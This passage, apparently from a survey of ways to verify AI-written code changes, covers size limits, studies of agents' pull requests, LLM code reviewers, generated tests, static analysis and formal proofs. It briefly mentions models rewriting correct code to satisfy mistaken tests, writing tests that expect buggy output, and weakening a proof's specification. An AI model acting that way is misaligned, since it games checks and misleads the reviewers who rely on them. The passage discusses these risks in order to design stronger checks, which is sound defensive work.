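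The selection of tasks matters even more. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are much more common among those than in the whole benchmark. Suppose that unfair tests make 16 of 100 tasks impossible to pass. A weak model that solves 40 of the other 84 fails 60 tasks, 16 of them (27%) because of the tests. A strong model that solves 80 of the 84 fails only 20 tasks, 16 of them (80%) because of the tests.

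The same tests can be a reasonable filter for a weak model's patches but a poor one for a strong model's. A weak model's patch is probably wrong if it fails a test, but when a very strong model's patch fails, somebody should read the test before asking the model to try again. Otherwise, in a repair loop, the model might change correct code until it satisfies a mistaken test.

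## Do limits on the size of a change make it safer to accept?

A patch can pass every test and still contain edits that nobody asked for, which a reviewer has to read. Many projects and search systems therefore limit how much a single change may touch. Software can enforce such a limit without a description of what the program should do, so even projects with no useful tests can use one. A limit makes each change quicker to read and easier to undo, but there is much less evidence that it makes a change more likely to be correct.

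### Ways to keep a change small

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of lines or files a diff can touch. Software rejects or flags any diff over the cap. Replacing one line usually counts as one removal and one addition, so a cap of ten lines allows only five replacements. An automatically generated file can use up the whole allowance even though nobody needs to read it. A model can also stay under a line cap by putting several statements on one line, which makes the code harder to read.

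Restricting the editable region limits where a change can go, but not how long it is. AlphaEvolve uses markers to set this region, and the model can still rewrite everything between them. A narrow region can also make a search less effective, as it did on AlphaEvolve's matrix task.

A search can also subtract a penalty for length from each program's score. Programs tend to grow during genetic programming, and researchers in that field have long used such penalties to slow the growth. Somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and the choice can change which program ranks higher. Suppose that a 100-line program scores 0.870 and a 130-line program scores 0.880. With a penalty of 0.001 per line, their scores become 0.770 and 0.750, so the shorter program ranks higher. With a penalty of 0.0001 per line, they become 0.860 and 0.867, so the longer one does.

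The last method is to ask the model for a minimal edit or train it to prefer one. This limit is the easiest to add but the least reliable. Lehman and colleagues' diff model sometimes wrote a big change even when the commit message described a small one.

People expect three benefits from all these limits. A reviewer has less to read and can give each line more attention. If the program breaks after a 20-line change, only those 20 lines are suspect. Undoing a small change also removes less unrelated work. The narrower search for the fault is the least certain benefit, because a change can trigger a fault in code it doesn't touch, as the small permission change behind the Cloudflare outage did.

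### Advice from before coding agents

The preference for small changes is older than language models. Google's public guide to code review says that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large. The number of files also matters, so 200 lines in one file may be fine, but 200 lines across 50 files is usually too large. Reviewers may reject a change just for being too large. According to the guide, small changes get faster and more thorough reviews, are less likely to introduce bugs, and waste less work if a reviewer rejects the whole approach. These reasons are based on experience, and the guide doesn't present measurements to support them.

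The best-known measurements come from a study published in 2006 by SmartBear, which sells code review software. It covered ten months at the network equipment maker Cisco, where about 50 developers reviewed 3.2 million lines of code in about 2,500 reviews. SmartBear recorded the number of lines, the time spent and the number of defects found in each review. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines when the change was larger or they read faster. SmartBear recommended reviewing fewer than 200 lines at a time, 400 at most, and reading no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour.

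The study counted the defects that reviewers found, and nobody knew how many they missed. A reviewer who finds four defects in 200 lines has a rate of 20 per thousand lines, and one who finds four in 800 lines has a rate of 5. The second reviewer may have got tired and missed a dozen more, or the larger change may have had fewer defects per line, for instance because much of it was repetitive. The advice is based on the first explanation, which is plausible, but the study's figures are consistent with both.

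### Larger pull requests from agents

Most of the recent evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of about 930,000 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers usually work with a subset of about 33,600 pull requests to popular projects, which includes details such as reviews and commits.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects merged 71.5% of these pull requests, closed 21.6% without merging, and had not yet decided on the rest. Larger changes were less likely to be merged, even after the study controlled for which agent wrote them and whether they had received a review.

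They also read 60 pull requests, half of them merged, and recorded the main reason for each outcome. Of the 30 that weren't merged, 10 failed because of a disagreement about design and 7 because the solution was incomplete. Scope came up only in a mixed group of four, which also covered style and stalled discussions. The sample is small and each pull request was given only one reason, but the results suggest that reviewers rarely reject a change just for its size. A cap on size might even make incomplete solutions more common.

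The link between size and review effort is clearer. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured effort by counting reviews and comments, and found that it had a correlation of about 0.6 with size. They then tried to predict which pull requests would be in the top fifth for effort, using only information available at submission. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pull request from the top fifth above a randomly chosen one from the rest, which is 0.5 for guessing.

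Dao and colleagues found that size alone predicted which pull requests would be costly with an AUC of 0.93 when they trained on earlier pull requests and tested on later ones. On repositories that weren't in the training data, the AUC fell to 0.65, while a model that also used information such as file types reached 0.83. A size threshold that works well in one project may therefore be a poor guide in another. Small changes can also be costly. Some of the costly pull requests that their model failed to flag were small and looked safe, but stalled because the agent couldn't deal with subjective feedback.

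They recommend flagging any pull request that adds more than 500 lines, but they didn't test the rule in a project. They also warn that a size limit could penalise necessary large refactors (restructuring that shouldn't change what the code does), so they suggest exempting pull requests linked to an issue.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) found that size was more useful for predicting review effort than acceptance. The length of a pull request's title and description predicted acceptance better than most measures of size. Neither effort nor acceptance was predicted very well. The models explained 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in the time to merge. The best model of acceptance was right for 92.0% of pull requests, while always predicting "accepted" would have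 been right for 91.8%.

Larger changes are also more likely to cause merge conflicts, which occur when two changes affect the same lines and the version control software can't combine them. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, tested this by simulating a merge for each of 107,026 agent pull requests that projects hadn't merged. About 28% had conflicts. They sorted the pull requests into ten groups by the number of lines added and deleted:

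| Median size of the group | Share with conflicts |
|---|---|
| 2 lines | 9.9% |
| 25 lines | nearly 30% |
| 46 to 185 lines | 32–33% |
| larger groups | slightly lower |

Nearly all of the increase happens below 50 lines. If this pattern holds, a cap of 400 or 500 lines would do little to prevent conflicts, and a cap low enough to help would block a lot of ordinary work. The figures cover only pull requests that were still open or that projects had closed without merging, about 15% of the full dataset, so they leave out every conflict that somebody resolved before a merge. Larger changes may also wait longer for a decision, which would give other people more time to edit the same lines.

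### Why studies of the same dataset disagree

Studies of agents' pull requests often contradict each other. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the studies disagree even on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's, and on whether projects merge them more or less readily. Several of the conflicting studies use the same dataset, AIDev, so differences in data can't fully explain the contradictions.

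One cause is that the dataset mixes agents with very different habits. Here is an invented example with two agents, each of which submits 1,000 pull requests:

| | Small changes merged | Large changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 720 of 900 (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Agent B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 405 of 900 (45%) |
| Both together | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) |

For each agent, projects merge large changes slightly more often than small ones. In the combined figures, projects merge large changes much less often, because most of them come from the agent that projects trust less. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

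*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a real case of the paradox in AIDev, although it concerns co-authorship and not size. Projects merged 53.8% of the pull requests that credited a co-author and 79.8% of the others, so human involvement appeared to lower the merge rate. Yet the merge rate for pull requests with a co-author was 41.2 percentage points higher among Copilot's and 33.5 points higher among Devin's. The combined figure was misleading because Codex wrote 64.9% of the pull requests, had a high merge rate, and rarely credited a co-author.

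The figures for single agents were also unreliable. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository, Devin's advantage shrank to 1.6 points. Copilot's shrank to 4.8 points once they also excluded pull requests with a single commit, many of which were unfinished drafts. Neither difference was statistically significant. A finding about size might not hold up under similar comparisons either.

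Nachuma and Zibran controlled for the agent, which removes the simplest version of this problem. But their model still estimates a single relationship between size and merging for all five agents, and that relationship may differ between agents. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed three of the agents separately. Each additional commit was associated with 2.11 times the odds of merging for Copilot and 1.57 times for Codex, but about 7% lower odds for Devin. Nachuma and Zibran, who combined the agents, found no significant relationship between the number of commits and merging. Opposite patterns may have partly cancelled out, though the two studies also controlled for different things.

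Researchers also count differently. "Size" can mean lines, files or commits, and a pull request can be large by one measure and small by another. Yoshioka and colleagues treated pull requests that were still open as unmerged, while Nachuma and Zibran left them out of their model. Which pull requests are selected can matter even more. Among those with a decision, about 77% were merged in the data of Nachuma and Zibran, compared with about 92% in the data of Pansuriya and colleagues, who also included human pull requests. The human ones can't explain the gap, because adding all 6,618 that Yoshioka and colleagues took from AIDev would have raised the 77% only to about 81%, even if every one had been merged. Nachuma and Zibran must have used quite a different selection from the same source than Pansuriya and colleagues did.

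Merging is also a flawed measure of quality. Yoshioka and colleagues found that the same account had submitted and merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests, so those merges don't show that anyone else approved of the code. Small changes may also get through more easily because people check them less. In the data of Dao and colleagues, 28.3% of pull requests were merged in under a minute, and these had a median of 68 changed lines, compared with 104 for the rest. A minute is too short to review 68 lines carefully, though some developers may have read the code before they opened the pull request.

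### What a correlation can't show about a cap

Even a perfect analysis of these pull requests couldn't show whether a size limit makes changes safer to accept, because hard tasks need larger changes. Suppose easy tasks take 20 lines and agents get 90% of them right, while hard tasks take 400 lines and agents get 50% right. Small changes would then be correct much more often than large ones, but a cap of 100 lines wouldn't make the hard tasks easier. The agent would have to split the work, leave part of it out or give up, and the correlation between size and correctness doesn't show how well any of these would turn out.

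None of these studies imposed a size limit on some changes and not on others. A controlled test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without a limit, then count both the wrong changes that reviewers and tests accepted and the tasks that the agent never finished. Counting unfinished tasks matters because a strict enough limit could lead to a very low rate of false acceptance by blocking nearly everything.

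Without such a test, the case for a cap depends mostly on the reasons behind it. The argument that there is less to read is sound for any single change. The argument that a small change carries less risk assumes that small edits have small effects and that large changes can be divided without losing anything.

### Small edits with large effects

The first assumption fails even for 4-Parity. The function has only 16 possible inputs, so it is easy to work out how much of its behaviour an edit changes:

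| Edit | Lines removed and added | Inputs with a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 2 with 3 | 1 and 1 | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Replace 2 with 4 | 1 and 1 | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Swap `b1` and `b2` in the sum | 1 and 1 | 0 of 16 |
| Replace the sum with the loop below | 1 and 5 | 0 of 16 |

```
    odd = 0
    for b in [b1, b2, b3, b4]:
        if b:
            odd = 1 - odd
    return odd
```

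The loop switches `odd` between 0 and 1 each time it reaches a one, so it gives the same results as the original. A cap of two changed lines would reject this rewrite but allow the edit that breaks the function on most inputs.

*ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2027) measured how common such mismatches are in programs that trade on financial markets. For each hour of past market data, a program gives four yes-or-no signals, for starting and ending a bet that the price will rise and for starting and ending a bet that it will fall. The distance between two programs is the share of hours in which their signals differ, much like the last column of the table above.

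With a traditional operator that edits the code directly, the rank correlation between the size of an edit and the resulting change in behaviour was 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that larger edits always change behaviour more. The ordinary correlation was 0.31, so edit size accounted for only about 10% of the variation in behaviour. Edit size therefore helps predict how much a program's behaviour will change, but not well enough for a size limit to work as a limit on behaviour.

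The relationship was much closer, with a rank correlation of 0.88, when a language model edited an English description of the program and then translated it into code. Of these edits, 9% seriously damaged the program's trading performance, compared with 14% of direct edits. This could be partly because the description includes the program's purpose. But Siper and colleagues had also trained the model to control how much its edits changed a program's behaviour, which may explain some of the improvement.

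Their experiments with that training suggest that a prompt alone may not keep changes small. They asked the model for a change of low, medium or high strength and measured how much behaviour actually changed. When they only added the word to the prompt, the correlation between the requested and measured change was 0.02, so the instruction had practically no effect. The correlation rose to 0.31 after training on examples labelled with their measured effect, and to 0.82 after further training that rewarded changes of the requested strength. The experiments used only one fairly small model and one special-purpose programming language. A stronger model might follow the instruction better, but it would be worth measuring this before relying on it.

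### Splitting a large change

The usual response to a cap is to divide the work. A reviewer of ten 50-line changes still has to read 500 lines, plus ten descriptions, and may have to reread some of the surrounding code. Dividing the work also doesn't remove faults by itself. If each change independently has a 2% chance of containing a fault, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the ten does. Splitting reduces the risk only if reviewers or tests catch more faults in the smaller pieces, which they may well do, particularly if each piece has a clear purpose and its own tests.

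Small changes can also interact. Suppose an application checks twice whether a customer owns an invoice, once in code that runs before every request and once in the function that deletes invoices. One pull request removes the check in the function because the shared code already does it. Another removes the shared check because the function already does it. Each is a few lines long and reasonable for the version of the program that its author saw. Once a project merges both, any customer can delete anyone's invoices. The edits are in different files, so the version control software reports no conflict. The conflict rates of Ogenrwot and Businge wouldn't include a case like this, because they cover only overlapping text. A reviewer of one large change that removed both checks would at least have had both deletions in front of them.

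The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and a reviewer considers a pair only if they happen to remember one change while reading the other. In the results described earlier, agents did much worse on chains of requests than on single requests, which is consistent with this concern.

Some changes can't be divided. A cap of one repair at a time would rule out coupled repairs like those in the damaged 4-Parity function. Renaming a function means updating every call to it, and merging only half of these edits would break the program. A developer can often work around this, for instance by keeping the old name as an alias until every call uses the new one. An automated search usually can't find such a workaround if it rejects every candidate that scores worse than its parent.

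A cap may also exclude the edits that help most. In the EvoTrace searches, replacing a core part of the algorithm was more likely to raise the score than the average edit, and such replacements tend to be long. Tuning a number fits under any cap, but the searches already did that often.

A cap on the size of each change also doesn't limit how many changes arrive. At the company where AI doubled the output of pull requests, the median pull request stayed well within the size limits that Google and SmartBear recommend, but reviewers commented on a much smaller share of pull requests.

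### Taking out unnecessary edits

Another approach is to let an agent write as much as it needs and then remove whatever the solution doesn't depend on. Mathai, Iyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing AI-Generated CodeSlop via Agent Trajectory Minimization* that much of the excess comes from how agents work. An agent tries an edit, runs the tests, and tries something else if they fail. Once the tests pass, it has no reason to remove the failed attempts.

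In one example, an agent wrote a patch for a memory leak in the Linux kernel that changed 21 lines in five separate places. Only three of those lines were necessary, and they were the same three that the human developer had changed. In an example from SymPy, the agent edited three files when changing a single line in one of them was enough.

Mathai and colleagues built a tool called TRIM that finds such leftovers by using the record of the agent's work. In the kernel example, the agent made three rounds of edits:

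1. TRIM removes everything from the first round and runs the tests. They still pass, so it discards those edits.
2. It does the same with the second round, and the tests pass again.
3. The third round can't be removed as a whole because it contains the fix, so TRIM tries removing its three edits one at a time. It discards two of them and keeps the third.

Keeping or removing each of the five places gives 32 combinations, and TRIM uses the record to avoid trying most of them. Delta debugging, an older method that uses only the final patch, needed roughly twice as much testing.

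Mathai and colleagues tested TRIM with four agent systems and report that it cut unnecessary edits by 17.9% to 32.9%, with a negligible loss of correctness. Nobody knows the shortest possible version of most patches, so they measured these cuts by how much shorter each patch became. They also asked agents to shorten their own patches. Depending on the setup, 3.8% to 44.9% of the resulting patches behaved differently from the original or were longer.

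This seems more promising than a cap, because it reduces what people have to read without blocking a repair that needs many lines. But TRIM uses the available tests to identify unnecessary lines. Suppose an agent adds the ownership check to the invoice function, and no test tries to delete another customer's invoice. Every test would still pass without the check, so TRIM could remove it. Code that handles rare errors is at risk for the same reason. When the tests are weak, removing edits can turn a correct patch into one that is merely plausible, so it would be safer to show a reviewer the proposed removals than to make them automatically.

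### Growth over many accepted changes

A limit on each change doesn't limit the program that the changes add up to. EvoTrace shows how much programs grow over a whole search. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the best program at the end of each search with the program it started from:

| | Runs | Median growth in lines | Median growth in numeric constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 59 | 1.33 times | 1.70 times |
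| Programming-contest problems | 62 | about 1.0 times | about 1.0 times |

On the mathematical problems, the number of constants grew faster than the number of lines, which is consistent with how often the searches tuned numbers. The median path from the starting program to the best one had only six steps. Growing by a third in six steps takes about 5% per step, or five extra lines in a 100-line program. A cap on the size of individual changes would rarely prevent growth this slow, but a penalty on the program's total length would increase with each added line.

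These figures aren't evidence that programs inevitably swell when models edit them. The contest programs were already long at the start and stayed about the same size. A third more code over 100 iterations is modest, and some of it is presumably useful. But the searches were short compared with the life of an ordinary software project, so they provide little evidence about what happens after thousands of accepted changes.

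### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, was far larger than a size limit would normally allow. It involved 535,496 lines in 11 days. At SmartBear's middle pace of 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,340 hours to read that much code, and 11 days contain only 264. Split into changes of 100 lines, Google's usual size, the port would have been more than 5,000 changes, or one every three minutes, day and night.

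A port is easier to check than most changes because the old program shows what the new one should do. Anyone can run both versions on the same input and compare the results, however large the port is. A new feature has no older version to compare with, and a bug fix is supposed to behave differently from the code it replaces. So a project that accepts a port of this size based on such comparisons can't assume it could accept equally large changes of other kinds.

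## Which checks can be added to tests and size limits?

Most changes, unlike ports, have no older version that shows the right output for any input, and the available tests may cover only part of what matters. Projects can also use review by a second language model, extra tests written by a model, static analysis, and formal proof. Each helps only to the extent that it catches wrong changes the existing checks miss.

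### A second model as reviewer

A model reviewer receives the request and the change, often with access to the rest of the repository, and returns a verdict with comments. Unlike a test suite, it can catch problems that nobody thought to test for, such as an invoice function that never checks who owns the invoice. It can also review every change, which human reviewers often can't.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often such verdicts are wrong. They took over 700 small programming tasks from three benchmarks, each with a description, a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged every program against its description without running it. With the shortest prompt, a model answered only yes or no. With the longest, it also had to explain any rejection and write a corrected version. These are the results on a benchmark called HumanEval:

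| Model | Correct programs rejected, short prompt | Correct programs rejected, long prompt | Buggy programs accepted, short prompt | Buggy programs accepted, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

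The longer prompt made every model stricter here. On MBPP, a larger benchmark, GPT-4o's false rejections rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections by their main reason. In almost half, the model claimed a general flaw in the logic, often without giving an input that would show it, and in 14% it relied on a requirement that the description didn't contain.

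False rejections matter much less in a search, which could generate more candidates to replace the correct ones it lost, than to a developer who had to investigate every rejection. If half of the candidates in a search were correct, about 97% of those GPT-4o accepted would be correct, given its rates for the short prompt. The 97% is optimistic, because a bug planted in a short function is probably easier to spot than a fault in a patch that has already passed its tests.

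*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested newer models, from the Claude 5.5 family, on plausible but wrong patches. At high effort, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. A gate that acted on the reviewer's comments as well as its verdict might catch some of these patches, but it could also reject more correct ones.

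In the same study, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a reproduction, such as an input with the output it produced. A reproduction makes a rejection much easier to check, because someone can run it. It doesn't always show that the rejection is correct, since most false alarms concerned behaviour that the official fix shared.

Jin and Chen also tried correcting the reviewing model's mistakes by running the code. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests from GPT-4o. It overturns the rejection if both versions pass and behave the same, or if only the original passes. Averaged over the five models, the false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, though most models accepted slightly more programs with bugs. Much of the gain probably comes from replacing the model's opinion with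 a reliable test suite, since the correct programs in a benchmark pass its tests by design. The gain is likely to be smaller in a project without such a suite.

### Model reviewers in use

OpenAI has a model review all of its internal pull requests. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive, and that the reviewer did significantly better with access to the whole repository than with only the diff. The reactions show that developers find the comments useful, but not what share of the faults the reviewer catches.

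*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined how developers responded to reviews by CodeRabbit, a commercial review agent. They accepted 36.4% of the reviews, rejected 56.3% and started a discussion about the rest. They rejected most of these reviews because a suggestion was invalid or didn't fit the project's practices. The acceptance rate has risen steadily since the tool's release.

Other deployments measure the share of comments that developers resolve. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) reports a figure of 73.8% at the appliance maker Beko. It also notes that closing a comment thread, or even applying the suggested edit, doesn't establish that the fault is gone. A developer can also close a thread because the comment was wrong.

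Some more direct evidence on model reviews comes from a controlled study cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). Expert developers who received reviews from a language model found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save any time. The model's comments had redirected their attention, so it may be better to show the comments only after a person has done a first reading.

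### Tests that a model writes

A model can also write tests for a change, but those tests may be wrong. *REAgent* (2026) counted a model's tests as correct only if they reproduced the original bug, passed once the human fix was in place, and didn't report any other breakage. With a plain prompt, 12.97% met this standard. With REAgent, which guides the model through repeated revisions, the average was between 23.44% and 46.41%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

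Coding agents often write tests while they work, and even imperfect tests might help them. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Two models usually wrote tests, so the researchers told them not to. Two others wrote no new tests for many tasks, so the researchers told them to write some.

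| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant. The savings for Kimi and DeepSeek were large, and their new tests had little visible benefit. But both solved slightly fewer tasks when told not to write new tests, and the results are compatible with a true loss of about six percentage points. The agents didn't always follow the instructions. Kimi, for example, still wrote new tests on about 30% of the tasks after being told not to. All four models could still run the project's existing tests.

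The effect may be weak partly because many of these files don't test much. For the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 5 assertions and 20 statements that print a value. Printing a value can help an agent understand the code, but it can't make a test fail.

A further problem arises when a model works out the expected result from the code. Suppose a model reads the damaged 4-Parity function, which uses modulo 3, and writes a test for two ones and two zeros. It follows the code, gets 2, and writes:

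```
assert parity(1, 1, 0, 0) == 2
```

This test passes on the damaged function and fails on the correct one, so it would reject the repair. A model that worked from the docstring would write a test that checks for 0. It is therefore safer to give the test writer the request and hide the new code, although a misreading of the request can still affect both the code and the test. For a bug fix, software can also discard any new test that already passes on the old program.

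Running generated tests on the current code is a useful filter for preserving existing behaviour, but it doesn't show whether that behaviour is right. Bhati describes TestGen-LLM, a system at Meta that discards generated tests unless they pass a series of checks. In an evaluation on Instagram's code, 75% of the generated test cases built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests the system recommended across several events. However, a test that exposes an existing bug fails on the current code, so a filter like this would remove it and keep a test that expects the bug.

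### Static analysis and type checking

A static analyser looks for errors without running the program. The most familiar kind is a type checker, which works out what kind of value each expression can have, such as a number or text. In a language with a sound type system, a program that passes can't add a number to text, whatever its input. Type checkers and compilers also catch names that don't exist, like those in some of GPT-4o's changes to the C projects.

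Other analysers track the range of values that a variable can hold. For example:

1. A program stores the length of a list in `n`. The analyser records that `n` is zero or more.
2. The program then divides by `n`. Zero is in the range, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero.
3. If someone puts the division inside `if n > 0:`, the analyser narrows the range to one or more at that point, and the warning disappears.

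An analyser can check how a function handles lists of every length, including ones that no test uses. But if it examines one function at a time, it may falsely warn that the function fails on an empty list when code in another file always adds an element first. Rice's theorem rules out an analyser that always gets such questions right.

A static analyser also can't check whether code serves its purpose unless someone supplies a rule. Both versions of 4-Parity take whole numbers and return a whole number, so a type checker accepts both. The invoice function without the ownership check has no type error either. A project could add a rule requiring every function that deletes a customer's data to call `check_owner` first. Unlike a coverage measure, such a rule can detect missing code. It can confirm that the call is there, but usually not that `check_owner` works.

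According to Bhati, GitHub scans changes from coding agents for security problems before the agents finalise a pull request. The scans use a static analyser, search the code for passwords and keys, and check for software libraries with known weaknesses. GitHub, as the vendor, reports that similar scans of its own agent's work have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities, but this count doesn't show how many problems the scans missed.

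Developers tend to ignore an analyser that raises too many false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) used language models to sort analyser warnings at a large company into real bugs and false alarms. The best method was right 93–94% of the time. The study mostly covered memory errors, which follow clearer patterns than many other bugs. A filter like this makes the analyser easier to use, but it can't find bugs the analyser missed.

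### Proving that code meets a specification

A formal proof can show that a program gives the right result for every input. The loop version of the parity function from the previous section is a convenient example. It sets `odd` to 0, goes through the bits, and replaces `odd` with `1 - odd` whenever it reaches a one. To prove that this works for a list of any length, someone has to find an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every step. Here the invariant is that `odd` equals the sum of the bits read so far, modulo 2. The proof then has three parts:

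1. Before the loop, the program has read no bits. The sum is 0 and so is `odd`.
2. If the invariant holds before a step, it also holds afterwards. A zero changes neither the sum nor `odd`, while a one switches both the parity of the sum and the value of `odd`.
3. At the end, the program has read every bit, so `odd` is the parity of the whole list.

A prover is software that checks such arguments, and it can often fill in the simple steps itself. A language model can write the program, the invariant and the proof, and nobody has to trust the model, because the prover rejects any step that doesn't follow. This is an important advantage over a model reviewer, which can approve a faulty change.

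A search through thousands of candidate programs is likely to find one that passes ordinary tests by luck. Requiring a proof prevents this if the prover is sound, however many candidates the search tries. The more common problem with proofs is that a correct program fails the check whenever the model can't find one.

The specification may still be wrong. The common-elements specification that Lahiri describes accepted a function that always returned an empty list, and a search could easily find such a gap. A specification may also leave out running time or memory use, and a proof usually assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. The model must not be able to weaken the specification or add assumptions. Many proof languages let the user assume a statement without proving it, so the gate has to reject proofs that use such assumptions.

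### Proving that two versions are equivalent

An equivalence checker uses the old program as the specification, so nobody has to write a new one. It treats the inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to search for values that would make the two programs give different outputs. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the programs give the same output for every input. For the modulo 3 edit, it would return a counterexample, such as two ones and two zeros. PatchDiff also searches for differences between two versions, but it does this by running tests, so it can't show that there are none.

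Equivalence checking suits changes that shouldn't affect behaviour, such as making a program faster or reorganising it. Like comparing a port with its original, it doesn't help with other kinds of change, and it treats any bug in the old version as correct. It also becomes much harder for large programs with complicated loops. The method is well established in chip design, where circuits have a fixed size and a mistake in a finished chip is very expensive.

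AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the description of an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's TPUs (machine-learning chips) to reduce the circuit's area and power use. The new version had to pass what Google calls robust verification methods to confirm that the circuit still did the same job, and the chip's designers also checked it. Google doesn't specify the methods, so it's unclear whether they included a formal proof of equivalence. Other design software later found the same simplification independently, which supports the view that the edit was correct but also means that Google would probably have got this saving anyway.

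AlphaEvolve achieved a 32% speedup in a piece of compiler-generated code used to run a language model. During the search, software compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This division of work is sensible because the search has to check many candidates quickly, and only the final version needs the slower expert check.

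People can also set up a task so that a bad change can't do certain kinds of damage. AlphaEvolve wrote a scoring function for the scheduler that assigns jobs to Google's machines. The function only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found suitable and available. A poor ranking could waste capacity, but it couldn't place a job on a machine without room for it. Google tested the function on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve's search hadn't used, then deployed it. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

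### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of wrong changes. If their errors are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of wrong changes get past both. If they miss exactly the same changes, the second check catches nothing new and 10% still get through.

Two checks can miss the same faults even if neither influences the other, because some faults are harder to find. Suppose that 80% of wrong changes are easy to catch, and each check misses 2% of them, while the other 20% are hard, and each check misses 42%. Each check then misses 10% overall. Even if the checks' errors are independent within each group, 3.6% of the wrong changes pass both.

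The difference matters most when correct proposals are rare. The last column below is for a hypothetical case in which 10% of proposals are correct and 90% of the correct ones pass both checks.

| How the errors are related | Wrong changes that pass both checks | Accepted changes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 91% |
| Some faults are harder for both checks | 3.6% | 74% |
| Both checks miss the same changes | 10% | 50% |

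A team can estimate how often two checks miss the same wrong changes by running both on changes it knows are wrong. If each check misses 10 out of 100 and their errors are independent, both should miss about one of the same changes. If both miss the same six, adding the second check reduces the number of missed changes from ten to six, instead of to about one. The test changes should resemble the wrong changes the generator produces, because the checks may share fewer misses on obvious bugs than on subtle ones.

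Requiring approval from two reviewers also increases false rejections. If each reviewer rejects 26% of correct programs, as GPT-4o did with the short prompt, and their errors are independent, about 45% of correct programs would be rejected.

### Why related models may miss the same faults

At OpenAI, the same Codex model that writes code also reviews it. Such a reviewer will probably share some of the generator's mistakes. A model that learned an incorrect fact about a library may write a call based on it and then approve the call for the same reason. If it takes "remove duplicates" to mean dropping every repeated number, it will probably do the same when reviewing. Jin and Chen also cite research in which model judges favoured outputs that resembled their own.

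A review by the same model can still be useful. Writing code and looking for faults are different tasks, and a reviewer with a fresh prompt may find a fault that the generator overlooked. Running the code can also reveal a mistake that both would otherwise miss.

Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap but won't remove it. Models learn from much of the same public code, and when a request is vague, every reviewer lacks the same information. Jin and Chen tested five models from five companies, and the same four kinds of reason were the most common in every model's wrong rejections. This suggests that the models review code in fairly similar ways, though it doesn't show that they rejected the same programs or would miss the same bugs.

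Adding a check that works in a different way seems more useful than getting another opinion from a similar model. A type checker applies the same rules however tidy the code is, and a test can fail even if every reviewer finds the change convincing. Bhati makes a similar argument for combining different kinds of evidence. But even very different checks can miss the same error if they all rely on the same mistaken specification.

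### Matching the checks to the risk

Applying every check to every change would be slow and would reject a lot of correct work. An extra check is worthwhile where it saves more than it costs. Suppose a review costs $50 of a developer's time, 2% of changes contain a serious fault, and the review catches half of these faults. The review then prevents a fault in 1% of changes, so it pays for itself if a fault costs more than $5,000 on average. A fault in a payment system may cost that much, but a typo in a help page is unlikely to.

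Meta has built a large system on this principle. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, which decides which changes can be merged without a human reviewer. Most changes from language models go through three stages:

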